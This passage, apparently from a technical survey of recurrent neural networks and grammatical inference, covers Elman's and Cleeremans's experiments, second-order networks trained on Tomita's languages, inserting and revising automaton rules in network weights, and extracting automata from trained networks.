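The 1989 network did much better after a small change to the training strings. The researchers kept the same inner diagram after T and after P but made some choices more likely in one branch than in the other. With the same amount of training, the network then predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of strings, wrongly in 11.3%, and favoured neither letter clearly in the rest. A letter counted as predicted if its unit had more than 60% of the total output activation. Accuracy fell to chance when the inner string reached seven letters. The test strings came from the unbiased grammar, so the network could not have guessed the first letter from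 the inner string.

The bias helps the network remember the first letter because forgetting it raises the error immediately, rather than only at the end. Suppose X has a probability of 0.8 at some point in one branch and 0.5 at the same point in the other. A network that has lost the first letter can at best predict a compromise such as 0.65, which raises its expected squared error on that unit by 0.15², or 0.0225, in both branches. It can lower this error at once by using whatever trace of the first letter remains in its context. The weight change that does so also makes the trace larger in the new state vector, which helps to preserve it for the next step.

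For the 1991 paper, the group shortened the inner strings by removing the loops on S and T. A network trained on 900,000 strings with equal probabilities predicted the last letter correctly 75% of the time. The 1989 network had failed completely on strings with equal probabilities, but its inner strings were longer and it had less than half as many training letters. After training on a biased version, in which one choice in each branch had a probability of 0.8, the 1991 network was correct 100% of the time. The researchers described the statistical difference between the branches as small, but a difference between 80% and 50% for the same choice is not especially small.

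They argued that natural language contains this kind of help. In "the dogs that chased the cat are playful", the plural subject affects which words are likely inside the relative clause, since a pack of dogs and a single dog tend to chase different things. The subject's number therefore helps a network that predicts every word even before it reaches "are".

The clusters in this network also show a limit of clustering as a way of finding states, because the distance between state vectors is not a reliable guide to whether two strings are equivalent. The state vectors after the same inner letters in the T branch and the P branch lay closer to each other than to vectors from other points in their own branch. The network could therefore use nearly the same weights in both branches and store the first letter as a slight shift, whereas the minimal automaton needs a separate copy of the inner diagram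 for each branch. Cutting the cluster tree at the level that matches the inner diagram would merge pairs of states that must stay distinct. In the network with 15 hidden units trained on the plain Reber grammar, a similar cut would split one state into several.

### Does it help to start small?

Cleeremans and his colleagues had overcome the difficulty by changing the probabilities in the language. Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993) proposed changing the order of training instead. His new language had nouns and verbs that agree in number, verbs that do or do not take an object, and relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls", which could contain further relative clauses. An SRN with 70 hidden units, trained on the full language from the start, failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes got the agreement right across a long clause but wrong between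 neighbouring words.

Elman's network succeeded when he trained it in five stages. The first used 10,000 simple sentences, and each later stage replaced another quarter of them with sentences containing relative clauses, until all were complex. The final mean cosine between the network's outputs and the true probabilities was 0.852, and the network also handled new sentences. Elman doubted that children receive input graded in this way, so he then used the full language throughout and limited the network's memory instead. At first he reset the context units to 0.5 after every third or fourth word, then after longer stretches, and in the last stage not at all. The first stage took 12 passes instead of five, but the result was as good. He had reported both findings in a 1991 conference paper, *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small*.

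He argued that a short memory hides most of the long-distance dependencies, so the network first learns the distinctions visible in short stretches, such as noun and verb or singular and plural. Gradient training changes the weights in small steps and cannot jump to a very different solution, so these early distinctions constrain what it finds later. He supported this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the state vectors vary most. In the successful network, one such direction carried the number of the main subject through an embedded clause. The failed network's vectors were noisier and less clearly separated.

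Even on Elman's account, starting small does not always help. A network trained on exclusive-or without the pair 1 and 1 will typically learn "at least one is 1" and be unable to revise this when that pair is added. A restricted sample helps only if what the network learns from it remains true of the full language.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut disputed the finding itself, most fully in a 1999 article. In their simulations, recurrent networks learned comparable artificial languages from the full range of sentences, and holding back the complex sentences at first often made learning worse. The harm grew as they made the languages more like English by adding semantic constraints to the grammatical ones. They concluded that learners may not need special teaching or a limited memory.

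The two sets of results are hard to reconcile completely, because Elman reported that his network's initial failure recurred with different architectures, learning rates and ranges of starting weights. But the effect of semantic constraints is what one would expect from the biased Reber grammar. If a noun makes some verbs more likely inside its relative clause, retaining the noun immediately improves the network's predictions, so complex sentences train the network to retain it. A network that starts with only simple sentences doesn't get this training, because those sentences have no relative clause across which to retain the noun.

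## Training a network to accept or reject strings

Elman and Cleeremans's group trained their networks on valid strings, with a prediction error after every symbol. Tomita's examples are whole strings labeled only as accepted or rejected, so a network learning from them gets one error at the end of each string, however long it is. Around 1990, three groups trained second-order networks on this task: Pollack at Ohio State University, C. Lee Giles and his colleagues at the NEC Research Institute and the University of Maryland, and Raymond Watrous and Gary Kuhn of Siemens and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

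### One weight for each possible move

In a second-order network, unit i computes

s_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk s_j(t) I_k(t) + b_i )

Each weight W_ijk multiplies the product of state unit j and input unit k. Only one input unit is on at a time, so when the input is symbol a, the terms for all other symbols are zero and the update becomes s_i(t+1) = g( Σ_j W_ija s_j(t) + b_i ). Each symbol thus has its own matrix of weights from the old state to the new one, and Blair and Pollack (1995) write the network this way in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*. An automaton's transition table has the same layout, with one column of next states per symbol.

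For "no 000", four units can stand for the states A, B, C and D, with the current state's unit near 1 and the others near 0. The table has a move from A to B on 0, so W_BA0 is 6 and the weights from A to the other three units on 0 are −6, with no biases. When the network reads a 0 in state A, unit B receives about 6 and goes to 0.998, while the others receive about −6 and go to 0.002. The remaining seven moves work the same way, so 32 weights hold the whole table. Training rarely produces such a tidy code, but *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1991) argued that the match between the equation and the table makes the moves easy to learn.

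In a first-order network, a symbol adds the same amount to a unit's total whatever the state is. Such a network therefore cannot compute parity if one of its state units also serves as the output, which should be on when the number of 1s so far is odd. After an even number of 1s, a 0 must leave this unit's total below the threshold and a 1 must lift it above, so a 1 must add more than a 0. After an odd number of 1s, a 1 must add less than a 0. No weights meet both conditions, however many state units the network has.

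Goudreau, Giles and colleagues, in *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks* (1994), proved the general result that, when units are either fully on or fully off, a single second-order layer is strictly more powerful than a single first-order layer. A first-order layer can implement any finite automaton if another layer computes the output from the state and some states are split into two equivalent copies. For parity, one unit can mean "odd before, and a 0 has just arrived" and another "even before, and a 1 has just arrived". Each is a simple threshold on the old units and the symbol, and the string has an odd number of 1s when either is on. The two units represent copies of the state "odd", which the output unit treats alike. Elman's network has such an output layer, so the limit on a single first-order layer does not apply to it.

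### How far back the error travels

The previous section gave the derivative for a single hidden unit and noted that Elman dropped the part that runs through earlier states. Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which Ronald Williams and David Zipser introduced in 1988, keeps it. For the second-order network,

∂s_i(t+1)/∂W_lmn = g′ · ( δ_il s_m(t) I_n(t) + Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk I_k(t) ∂s_j(t)/∂W_lmn )

where δ_il is 1 if i = l and 0 otherwise. The first term is the weight's direct effect at this step. The second carries forward the effect it has already had on every state unit. All the derivatives start at zero, the computer updates them after each symbol, and at the end of the string it multiplies the output unit's derivatives by the output error to get the weight changes.

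RTRL does not revisit earlier symbols in the string, but it requires a lot of computation. With N state units and L input units there are LN² weights, and each has N derivatives. A network with 10 state units and 3 input units has 300 weights and 3,000 derivatives. Each new derivative is a sum over ten old ones, so every symbol requires about 30,000 multiplications. Watrous and Kuhn computed the same complete gradient by working backward from the end of the string.

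Pollack used a method that needed less computation. The network has a target only for the accept unit at the end of the string, and the right values for the other units are unknown. He trained the weights into the accept unit on the final step. For the weights into the state units, he sent the error back only as far as the second-to-last state. He considered sending it back through the entire string, but thought this had had only modest success elsewhere, probably because the corrections at different steps conflict. As with Elman's method, a late error cannot directly correct how the network stored the first few symbols. The network has to learn to store them from short strings in which they come near the end.

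### The end symbol and the order of the strings

Giles's group added a third symbol that marks the end of every string. Without it, the output unit has to be one of the state units and correctly classify every prefix. The end symbol makes the network apply one more map, F_end, before its output is read, so the state vectors can lie anywhere as long as F_end separates the accepted ones from the rejected ones. Forcada notes that this is equivalent to adding an output layer, so by Goudreau's result it also lets a first-order network compute parity.

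In the 1989 conference paper *Higher Order Recurrent Networks & Grammatical Inference*, Giles, Sun and colleagues trained networks on Tomita's language number 5, which consists of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. They began with 30 strings of at most four symbols, then added the strings of up to ten symbols that the network got wrong, about 30 more. Networks with three, four or five state units learned the language from these 60 or so strings, usually within 500 passes, and made no mistakes on any string of up to 20 symbols. A first-order network could also learn the language, but much more slowly.

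By 1991 the procedure was more systematic. The network trained on a small subset of the strings until it classified them all correctly or had made 1,000 passes (epochs) through them. The program then added ten strings that the network still misclassified and trained it again, for up to about 20 rounds. Adding only a few strings at a time was meant to keep a batch of difficult ones from pushing the weights into a poor solution. Training was much faster and succeeded more often when the strings were presented in alphabetical order, with equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones, than in random order. Short strings probably help because the error fades little when it travels back through only a few steps.

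Giles's use of short strings only partly resembles Elman's "starting small". Elman simplified the grammar or shortened the network's memory, whereas Giles's short strings come from the full language. For example, every transition in the automaton for "no 000" already occurs in strings of four symbols.

### Pollack's runs on Tomita's strings

Pollack described his network as two networks, one of which computes the other's weights from the current state. Multiplying them out gives a single second-order network with three state units and an accept unit. Each of these four units has a weight for every pairing of one of two values (the input or a constant) with one of four others (the three state units or a constant), which makes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 weights.

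He ran each of Tomita's training sets ten times from different random weights. A run counted as successful if, within 1,000 epochs, every accepted string gave an output above 0.6 and every rejected one an output below 0.4. (His article once gives the limit as 100 cycles, which cannot be right, since most of the averages are higher.) Watrous and Kuhn then trained what they call a mathematically identical network on the same strings plus the empty string, using the complete gradient and five starting points per language. They tested it on all 2,047 strings up to length 10. The table counts any output from 0.1 to 0.9 as wrong. Its last column gives the score of a machine that always gives the more common verdict.

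| Language | Pollack: successful runs of 10 | Average epochs in those runs | Watrous and Kuhn: perfect runs of 5 | Their best accuracy | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54 | 2 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 787 | 2 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 7 | 213 | 0 | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| 4 ("no 000") | 10 | 251 | 0 | 60.9% | 53.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 637 | 0 | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| 6 | 0 | – | 0 | 46.2% | 66.6% |
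| 7 | 5 | 595 | 0 | 55.7% | 72.6% |

Pollack's percentages cover only the training strings. When he plotted which strings up to length 9 each of his seven trained networks accepted or rejected, none matched Tomita's minimal automaton. He attributed this partly to dead states, which his networks generally failed to form and which Tomita's hill-climber had without needing to learn them. Yet language 6, which has no dead state, was the worst of the seven. *Language Induction by Phase Transition in Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack's shorter account from 1990, reports that the first successful run on language 6 took several restarts and thousands of cycles, "cause unknown".

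For "no 000" and language 1, the state vectors formed clusters like the states of an automaton, but for languages 3, 6 and 7 they formed patterns that seemed to have infinitely many states.

### What the complete gradient added

Watrous and Kuhn called the complete gradient a key element in their results. Their comparison with Pollack comes close to a controlled experiment, although they also used a different optimiser and marked the end of each string with two extra symbols. On Tomita's strings, their method found correct networks only for languages 1 and 2. The training sets for these two languages contain nearly all the accepted strings up to length 10 (9 of 11 for language 1 and 5 of 6 for language 2). One network for language 3 fitted its training strings with a mean squared error below a billionth but classified only 78% of the test strings correctly.

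Next they replaced Tomita's 20 strings for "no 000" with a random tenth of all strings up to length 10, about 200 strings. One of the five networks now classified every string up to length 15 correctly, and the other four correctly classified between 92% and 99.9% of strings up to length 10. One of those four wrongly accepted 000 and 1000, gave an uncertain answer on 0100, and made no other errors up to length 15. It had learned to reject the many longer strings that contain 000 but not 000 itself, which its random sample had left out. Giles's training order, which begins with the shortest strings, would have exposed this error early.

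A larger network did not make up for a lack of training strings. On Tomita's 21 strings for language 5, a network with 11 state units and 288 weights fitted the data in all five runs, but its accuracy on the test strings was 39% to 63%, lower than always answering "reject" would have scored. Giles's group had needed only about 60 strings for the same language, but those included every string up to length 10 that the growing network got wrong. Together, these results support much of Pollack's complaint about the "impoverished" data.

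In a 1991 experiment, Giles and colleagues had a program generate a random automaton, whose minimal form had ten states, and did not look at it until they had finished. They trained second-order networks with 6 and with 10 state units on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order, nearly all the strings up to length 9. Both runs with 10 units and one of the two with 6 learned all 1,000 strings. On the 65,535 strings up to length 15, the trained networks usually made errors on less than 1%. The automaton extracted from them was the correct one, so it made no errors. According to Forcada's summary, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) also reported that, for many of the networks, the extracted automaton classified new strings better than the network it came from.

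### Strings much longer than the training strings

Watrous and Kuhn tested two networks for language 1 that had correctly classified every string up to length 15. They gave each a string of a hundred 1s. One accepted it with no loss of output strength, and rejected strings of ninety-nine 1s with a 0 added at the beginning or the end. In the other, the state units began to oscillate after about the 30th symbol, the output fell to near zero, and the network rejected the string, although it belongs to the language. Two networks for language 2 passed a similar test with a hundred alternating symbols.

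A network that classifies all 65,535 short strings correctly may still misclassify long ones, and only a handful of the tests used strings as long as a hundred symbols. *Induction of Finite-State Languages Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1992) claims that its solutions correctly recognise strings of arbitrary length, which tests of this kind cannot show.

Pollack had seen a network begin to handle short and endless strings differently during training. He trained a network with two state units, an accept unit and 18 weights on odd parity, using 13 strings of at most five symbols. He saved the weights after each of 200 epochs and tested every version on strings of one to twenty-five 1s, for which the correct answer alternates between accept and reject.

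At first the network could not distinguish between strings longer than one symbol. Between epochs 60 and 80 it got steadily better at separating the shorter ones. At epoch 84 it separated the training strings, but its output on longer and longer runs of 1s still settled near 0.6, so it could not have recognised parity in general. At epoch 85 the output alternated indefinitely between two values instead of settling. The gap between them was narrow at first and widened quickly with further training.

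The single unit from the first section shows how a small weight change can do this. With the bias again at −w/2, take w = −3.9. The unit jumps back and forth across 0.5, but each step shrinks the difference between two starting values by at least 2.5%, so the results are still easy to tell apart after ten steps but not after a thousand. At w = −4.1 the unit instead ends up alternating indefinitely between about 0.37 and 0.63. The two units give nearly the same outputs for short strings, but only the second can keep track of parity in strings of any length. A change like this from one type of long-run behaviour to another is called a bifurcation.

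A network can fit the training examples without learning the intended rule exactly. Pollack had expected his networks to learn exclusive-or and apply it at each step. But training stops when accepted strings give outputs above 0.8 and rejected strings give outputs below 0.2, and a network that computes exclusive-or this loosely drifts towards one value when its outputs are fed back into it.

Pollack called the jump a new form of induction and compared it to a flash of insight. His evidence was one network trained on a language with two states. The jump was in the network's behaviour on endless strings, while its performance on short strings, which the training error measures, had been improving for some time.

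In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe returned to parity, training recurrent networks to give the parity of a stream of bits. With enough training, the networks abruptly began to answer correctly on sequences of any length. They explain this with a theory that training tends to merge the state vectors of different sequences until they form a finite automaton for the task. The theory also fits the failure on the embedded Reber grammar, where merging erased the network's memory of the first letter. Merging does no harm in parity, because sequences with the same running answer are equivalent.

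### Comparing the two kinds of network

In theory, a single second-order layer can represent more than a first-order one, but it isn't necessarily easier to train. Giles's group reported in 1991, as a preliminary result, that first-order networks led to the same extracted automata but converged less often and took longer. Clifford Miller and Giles compared the two kinds further in *Experimental Comparison of the Effect of Order in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993). The two learned and generalised about equally well on small grammars, but the second-order networks did both clearly better on a random ten-state grammar. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* (1994), Peter Manolios and Robert Fanelli gave a first-order network two recurrent layers, trained it with the full gradient, and found that it could also learn to classify strings.

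Horne and Giles, in *An experimental comparison of recurrent neural networks* (1995), ran the broadest comparison, with ten kinds of network and 100 runs of each on two target machines. One was a random machine with six states. The other had 64 states, but its output depended only on the current input and on the input and output three steps earlier. They split the 254 strings of one to seven symbols at random into equal training and test sets. The table gives the average test error for networks with at most 60 weights.

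| Network | Six-state random machine | 64-state machine |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 26.5% | 16.0% |
| Second-order, products only | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| Second-order, with first-order terms added | 5.7% | 25.8% |
| Elman's SRN | 12.7% | 24.9% |
| Network fed its recent inputs and outputs | 16.9% | 0.1% |
| Network fed its recent inputs only, no recurrence | 33.8% | 15.8% |

The products helped a great deal on the random machine but not on the other one, where the plain first-order network had lower error. A network with no recurrence did just as well there as the first-order network, so the score is not evidence that the first-order network had learned the machine's states. The network with the lowest error on that machine received recent inputs and outputs directly, which is all the information the rule needs. Giving every network six state variables changed little. The second-order network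 then learned all its training strings perfectly in 31 of the 100 runs on the 64-state machine, but it still misclassified a quarter of the test strings on average.

Horne and Giles concluded that gradient training often failed to find solutions that a network could represent. They did not claim that their ranking of the networks would hold on other problems, and it may partly reflect training each network on only 127 short strings.

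### English sentences

All of these targets had a known automaton. In *Natural Language Grammatical Inference with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2000), Steve Lawrence, Giles and Sandiway Fong instead trained networks to separate grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, such as "I am eager for John to be here" from "I am eager John to be here". The examples came from a linguistics textbook, and the networks read each sentence as a sequence of word categories rather than words. The researchers wanted the networks to judge sentences as native speakers do, without building in any of the innate grammar that Chomsky's theory assumes.

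Training was difficult at first, in ways that researchers had not expected from their work on small grammars. The networks learned a substantial part of the task only after Lawrence and his colleagues added several techniques to make gradient training converge, and some architectures, including Elman's, did better than others. They then extracted automata from the trained networks, but had no true automaton to compare them with. A few hundred sentences coded as word categories are a small sample of English, so success on them would be little evidence of how the networks would handle longer or more unusual sentences.

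## Building known rules into a network and correcting them

Christian Omlin and Lee Giles wrote some transitions of an automaton for a regular language into the weights of a second-order network before training, and the network learned the rest from the training strings. In *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks* (1992), they call the inserted transitions hints. Lawrence and his colleagues, by contrast, built no grammar into the networks they trained on English.

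### Three weights for each transition

Omlin and Giles give each state of the automaton its own unit and add one output unit. A single number H, the rule strength, sets the size of all the programmed weights. Suppose symbol k takes the automaton from state j to state i. For that symbol, the weight from unit j to unit i is +H, which turns on the new state's unit, and the weight from unit j to itself is −H, which turns off the old state's unit. If i and j are the same state, the weight from the unit to itself is +H instead. The weight from unit j to the output unit for that symbol is +H if state i is accepting and −H otherwise.

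Every unit has a bias of −H/2, and all the other weights are zero. A unit that receives one full signal through a weight of +H therefore has a total input of +H/2, and a unit that receives no signal has a total input of −H/2.

For "no 000", the eight entries of the transition table become these weights:

| Transition | Weights set to +H | Weights set to −H |
|---|---|---|
| A on 0 to B | A to B, A to output | A to A |
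| A on 1 to A | A to A, A to output | |
| B on 0 to C | B to C, B to output | B to B |
| B on 1 to A | B to A, B to output | B to B |
| C on 0 to D | C to D | C to C, C to output |
| C on 1 to A | C to A, C to output | C to C |
| D on 0 to D | D to D | D to output |
| D on 1 to D | D to D | D to output |

This uses 21 of the 50 weights in a network with five units and two symbols. The hand-made network in the previous section used all 32 of its weights for the same transitions and had no output unit.

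With H = 8 the bias is −4. Before the first symbol, A's unit is at 1, and so is the output unit, because the empty string is in the language. The other units are at 0. When the network reads a 0, B's unit gets 8 − 4 = 4 and goes to g(4), or 0.982. C and D get only the bias and go to 0.018. A gets −8 − 4 = −12 and drops almost to 0. The bias alone would have switched A off here, so the weight of −H only adds a safety margin, which is useful once the other weights are no longer zero. The next steps start from these slightly inexact values:

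| String read | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| 00 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.973 |
| 000 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.982 | 0.000 |
| 0001 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.979 | 0.000 |

Omlin and Giles proved that, for any automaton, the small errors do not build up when H is large enough. They also hoped such networks could be built directly as chips.

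### Starting from part of an automaton

Programming transitions into a network helps with learning when only some of them are known, since a fully known automaton leaves nothing to train. Omlin and Giles programmed the known transitions and gave the remaining weights small random values. They wanted to program as few weights as possible so that training could freely adapt the rest.

Suppose the only known rule is that no string containing 000 is acceptable. In the automaton, this means that D leads to D on both symbols, which fixes four of the 50 weights. D's unit then works as a latch from the start. With H = 8, it has attractors near 0.98 and 0.02 and stays near whichever one it reaches. Pollack's networks generally failed to form such a state, so this rule is useful to program in. The network still has to learn which strings should switch the latch on. It also begins by rejecting every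 string, because the output unit has a bias of −4 and no programmed weight turns it on yet. Training has to undo this side effect of the recipe.

A hint has to be a transition between particular states. The rule "the string must not contain 000" defines the language completely, but one can't program it into the network without first working out the automaton. One can assign any unit to the dead state, because the names of the states are arbitrary.

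Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, report that even weak hints seemed to improve convergence time by an order of magnitude. They later described the saving as "proportional" to the amount of knowledge inserted. The quotation marks are theirs, so this was probably a loose trend rather than a measured linear relationship. A large saving is plausible because a hint such as the latch gives the network a way to keep information over many symbols, which is hard to learn by gradient training. Faster convergence means that the network fits its training strings sooner, but not necessarily that it classifies new ones better.

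The random values in the free weights also disturb the programmed transitions. In a 1994 version of their stability paper, Omlin and Giles showed that a fully programmed automaton still works correctly if these values are small enough for the chosen H and the size of the network. They interpreted this as tolerance to noise in the weights. They cautioned that the result proves only that such a network exists, and did not claim that training could find one.

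### How strong to make a rule

If H is 4 or less, a unit that feeds only itself through a weight of +H has a single attractor at 0.5, so the latch eventually loses its stored value. With H = 3, the programmed network fails on "no 000". It rejects 00, which belongs to the language, with an output of 0.47. It correctly outputs 0.02 after 000, but each 1 that follows weakens the latch. After six 1s the output has risen to 0.54, so the network wrongly accepts 000111111.

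The second error contradicts a corollary in the 1994 paper, which states that a programmed network with H at or below 4 will misclassify only strings that are in the language. The proof covers only the case where a signal decays to 0.5 on a string that should be accepted. In this network, D's unit also decays to 0.5, and it can then no longer override the other units, which are raising the output.

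Making H very large causes a different problem, because training needs the slope of g. When a unit holds itself on through a weight of H, back-propagating an error one step through that weight multiplies it by H times the slope of g at the value the unit holds. For H = 5 this factor is 0.62, so about 9% of the error is left after five steps. For H = 8 it is 0.17, which leaves about an eight-thousandth after five steps. For H = 16 it is about 0.005, which leaves practically nothing.

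The more firmly a unit holds its memory, the less training can correct what the unit stored several symbols ago. Giles's practice of training on the shortest strings first should help. A programmer who knows all the rules correctly can make H as large as the hardware allows, because nothing has to change afterwards. A programmer who plans to train the network, especially one unsure of the rules, needs an H only slightly above 4.

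### Finding and correcting a wrong rule

Rules inserted into a network can be wrong as well as incomplete. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks*, propose inserting the rules, training the network on labelled strings, extracting an automaton from it, and comparing the automaton's transitions with the inserted ones. The extraction divides the space of state vectors into regions and records which region leads to which. Training has kept the inserted transitions that also appear in the extracted automaton, and has replaced those for which the automaton has a different transition.

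If someone programs the "no 000" network so that the transition from C on 0 leads to A instead of D, and the other seven transitions are correct, no path leads to D and the network accepts every string. At H = 8, its output after 000 is 0.98. The training set labels 000 as rejected, so there is a large error to correct.

The quickest correction is to lower the weight from C to the output unit for the symbol 0. This makes the network reject 000 but leaves the wrong transition in place. After 000 the network is still in state A, as if it had read nothing, so it accepts 0001. Only strings that continue after the 000 produce an error that can lower the weight from C to A and raise the weight from C to D, and that error has to travel back at least one step further. A training set in which 000 occurs only at the ends of strings would never reveal the problem, but 100010 and 100001, from the list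 of rejected strings in the first section, do.

Strong programming protects correct rules from damage, but it also makes wrong rules harder to correct. The first correction depends on the slope of g at the output unit, which is very small when the unit's output is close to the wrong extreme. At H = 16 the slope is about sixty times smaller than at H = 8.

Comparing the automata also requires knowing which states correspond. Training may have changed what each unit does, so it is safer to pair the two start states and follow the same symbols through both automata than to match states by their units. In the example, the two automata agree after 0 and after 00. After 000, the inserted automaton is back in its start state, while the extracted one, if training succeeded, is in a rejecting state that it never leaves. The transition that changed is therefore the one from C on 0.

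Omlin and Giles tested the procedure on a fairly large, randomly generated grammar. Because they knew the true automaton, they could insert both correct and incorrect rules into the network. Training preserved the correct rules and corrected the incorrect ones. Giles and Omlin (1993) had reported the same outcome in *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules in Dynamically Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*.

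The 1993 paper defines an incorrect rule as one that is inconsistent with the data, while the 1996 paper defines it as one that is absent from the grammar that generated the strings. A rule can be absent from the grammar and still be consistent with the data, as when 000 occurs only at the ends of the training strings. Training then gives no reason to change the rule, and it looks confirmed in the comparison. So when the extracted automaton keeps a rule, this is evidence for the rule only if the training strings could have shown it to be false.

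Outside a laboratory test, it is also hard to tell why a rule changed. Training on the strings may have corrected a wrong rule or damaged a correct one, or the extraction may have made a mistake. Omlin and Giles could tell these cases apart because they had the true automaton. Their main evidence in 1996 comes from a single grammar, so it shows that gradient training can revise rules of this kind, but not how reliably it does so for other grammars.

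### Rules that training cannot destroy

Paolo Frasconi, Marco Gori, Marco Maggini and Giovanni Soda had started to program automata into first-order networks in 1991, with speech recognition in mind. One subnetwork held the explicit rules, another learned from examples, and a third combined their outputs. The learned subnetwork could thus make up for gaps in the rules without sharing weights with the rule subnetwork.

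A first-order unit cannot respond directly to the combination of a state and a symbol, so Frasconi and his colleagues put three more layers of units between one state and the next. They restricted the incoming weights so that these units behaved like logical AND and OR. An AND unit can detect that the network is in state j and reading symbol k, and an OR unit can detect any of the combinations that lead to state i.

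They also required successive states to differ in only one unit. Two ordinary states, each with its own unit on, differ in two, so they inserted a temporary state with both units on. If the same symbol leads from state i to state j and back, as a 1 does in parity, the temporary state is the same in both directions and therefore ambiguous. The construction resolves this by adding more states. The first version could not handle automata with cycles other than self-loops, but a 1993 version handled all of them.

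Omlin and Giles summarised the first-order method to compare it with their own second-order one. By their account, the first-order method needs at most 2mn − m + 3n units and m(n² + m + 5n − 5) + 6n weights for an automaton with n states and m symbols. For "no 000", that is up to 26 units and 90 weights, compared with 5 units and 21 weights in the second-order network. For a hundred states and two symbols, it is up to 698 units and 21,594 weights, compared with 101 units and at most 600 weights.

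The extra machinery in Frasconi's networks lets a change of state take a variable number of steps. This is useful for speech, where the same sound can last for a shorter or longer time. The weight from a unit to itself and the input from the other units control how long the change takes. Omlin and Giles's network changes state at every symbol, which suits strings of 0s and 1s better than a sound wave.

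Frasconi, Gori and Soda (1995), in *Recurrent neural networks and prior knowledge for sequence processing*, extended the method to nondeterministic automata, in which a state and a symbol may allow several next states. Their algorithm produces a network together with a region of permitted weights. As long as the weights stay inside this region, training can tune the network to the data without destroying the inserted rules. The constraint therefore prevents rule revision, which Omlin and Giles's network allows because the data can overrule an inserted rule. A wrong rule would survive any amount of contrary evidence, and the learned subnetwork would have to compensate for it. The constraint suits a speech engineer who is sure of the rules, for example because they state which sounds a word consists of.

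### Proteins, and what became of the cycle

Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik applied the same idea to a problem where nobody had the correct rules, unlike the experiments on random grammars, where the experimenters had made up both the errors in the rules and the correct answer. They started with the Chou–Fasman algorithm, a hand-made procedure that uses the order of a protein's amino acids to predict which stretches will coil into helices and which will form sheets. They expressed the algorithm as a finite-state machine, translated the machine into a network, and trained the network on proteins of known structure. In their 1993 results, the refined network predicted structure more accurately than both the original algorithm and an ordinary network trained without the rules. Omlin and Giles cited this work as an example of revising a theory that is both incomplete and possibly incorrect. Because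 Maclin and Shavlik judged success by accuracy on proteins, their results support using rules as a starting point but could not show that training had corrected each wrong rule.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built rules that involve no memory into networks, trained the networks on examples, and then extracted the revised rules. The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and more accurate than the rules from methods that revise symbolic rules directly. Towell and Shavlik also called the extracted rules comprehensible to people. The work on random grammars also needed a comparison with direct revision, because state merging and other symbolic methods could have revised an automaton without a network.

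*Equivalence in Knowledge Representation* (Giles, Omlin and Thornber, 1999) extended the programming of weights from ordinary automata to more general fuzzy systems, in which a string can belong to a language to some degree. The handbook *A Field Guide to Dynamical Recurrent Networks* (2001) covers both the first-order and second-order methods, and Frasconi, Giles, Gori and Omlin co-wrote its chapter on inserting prior knowledge.

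Mooney and Shavlik later described the 1990s work on using learning to revise engineered rules, as background for combining knowledge engineering with modern machine learning. In 2017, Giles returned to second-order networks and the Tomita languages with Wang and colleagues to study rule extraction. They found that they could extract rules stably, and that in some cases these rules outperformed the networks.

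## Extracting an automaton with a grid over the network's states

To see which inserted rules had survived training, Omlin and Giles first had to turn the trained network back into an automaton. They used a procedure that Giles and colleagues had called dynamic state partitioning in their 1991 work on unknown grammars. It relies on the hypothesis that as a network learns a regular language, its state vectors gather in well-separated clusters, which correspond to the states of some automaton. If they do, the exact shape of the clusters matters little, and even a crude grid over the space of state vectors should keep them apart.

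The procedure has seven steps:

1. Cut the range of each of the N state units, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This divides the space of state vectors into q^N cells.
2. Take the network's initial state vector. Its cell becomes the start state of the automaton, and the vector becomes the cell's representative.
3. Apply the network to the representative once for each symbol of the alphabet, and note the cell in which each resulting vector lies.
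4. If the search has not reached that cell before, make it a new state and keep the vector as its representative. If it has, record the transition and discard the vector.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every representative, in the order in which the search found them.
6. Stop when no representative is left to process.
7. Mark each state as accepting or rejecting according to the network's verdict on its representative, then minimize the automaton.

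The search always ends, because the grid has finitely many cells, and it always produces a complete automaton, because each representative has exactly one successor for each symbol. It only requires setting the network to a given state vector and applying one symbol, so it needs no list of strings. Giles's group pointed out that it therefore works for any recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time, whatever the network's order or number of layers.

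### A search with two units

Omlin and Giles illustrate the search with "no 000", two state units and q = 3. A hand-made network of the same size shows the steps in numbers. Let x and y be the activations of its two units and g the logistic function. On reading a 0, the network computes

x′ = g(16x + 12y − 10), y′ = g(6 − 12x)

and on reading a 1,

x′ = g(12x − 12y − 2.5), y′ = g(0.2)

It starts at (0, 0) and accepts a string unless x ends up more than 0.1 above y. With q = 3, each unit has a low, a middle and a high third, which makes nine cells. If the search tries 0 before 1, it numbers the cells in this order:

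| Cell | x | y | Representative | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | (0.00, 0.00) | 2 | 3 | accept |
| 2 | low | high | (0.00, 1.00) | 4 | 3 | accept |
| 3 | low | middle | (0.08, 0.55) | 2 | 3 | accept |
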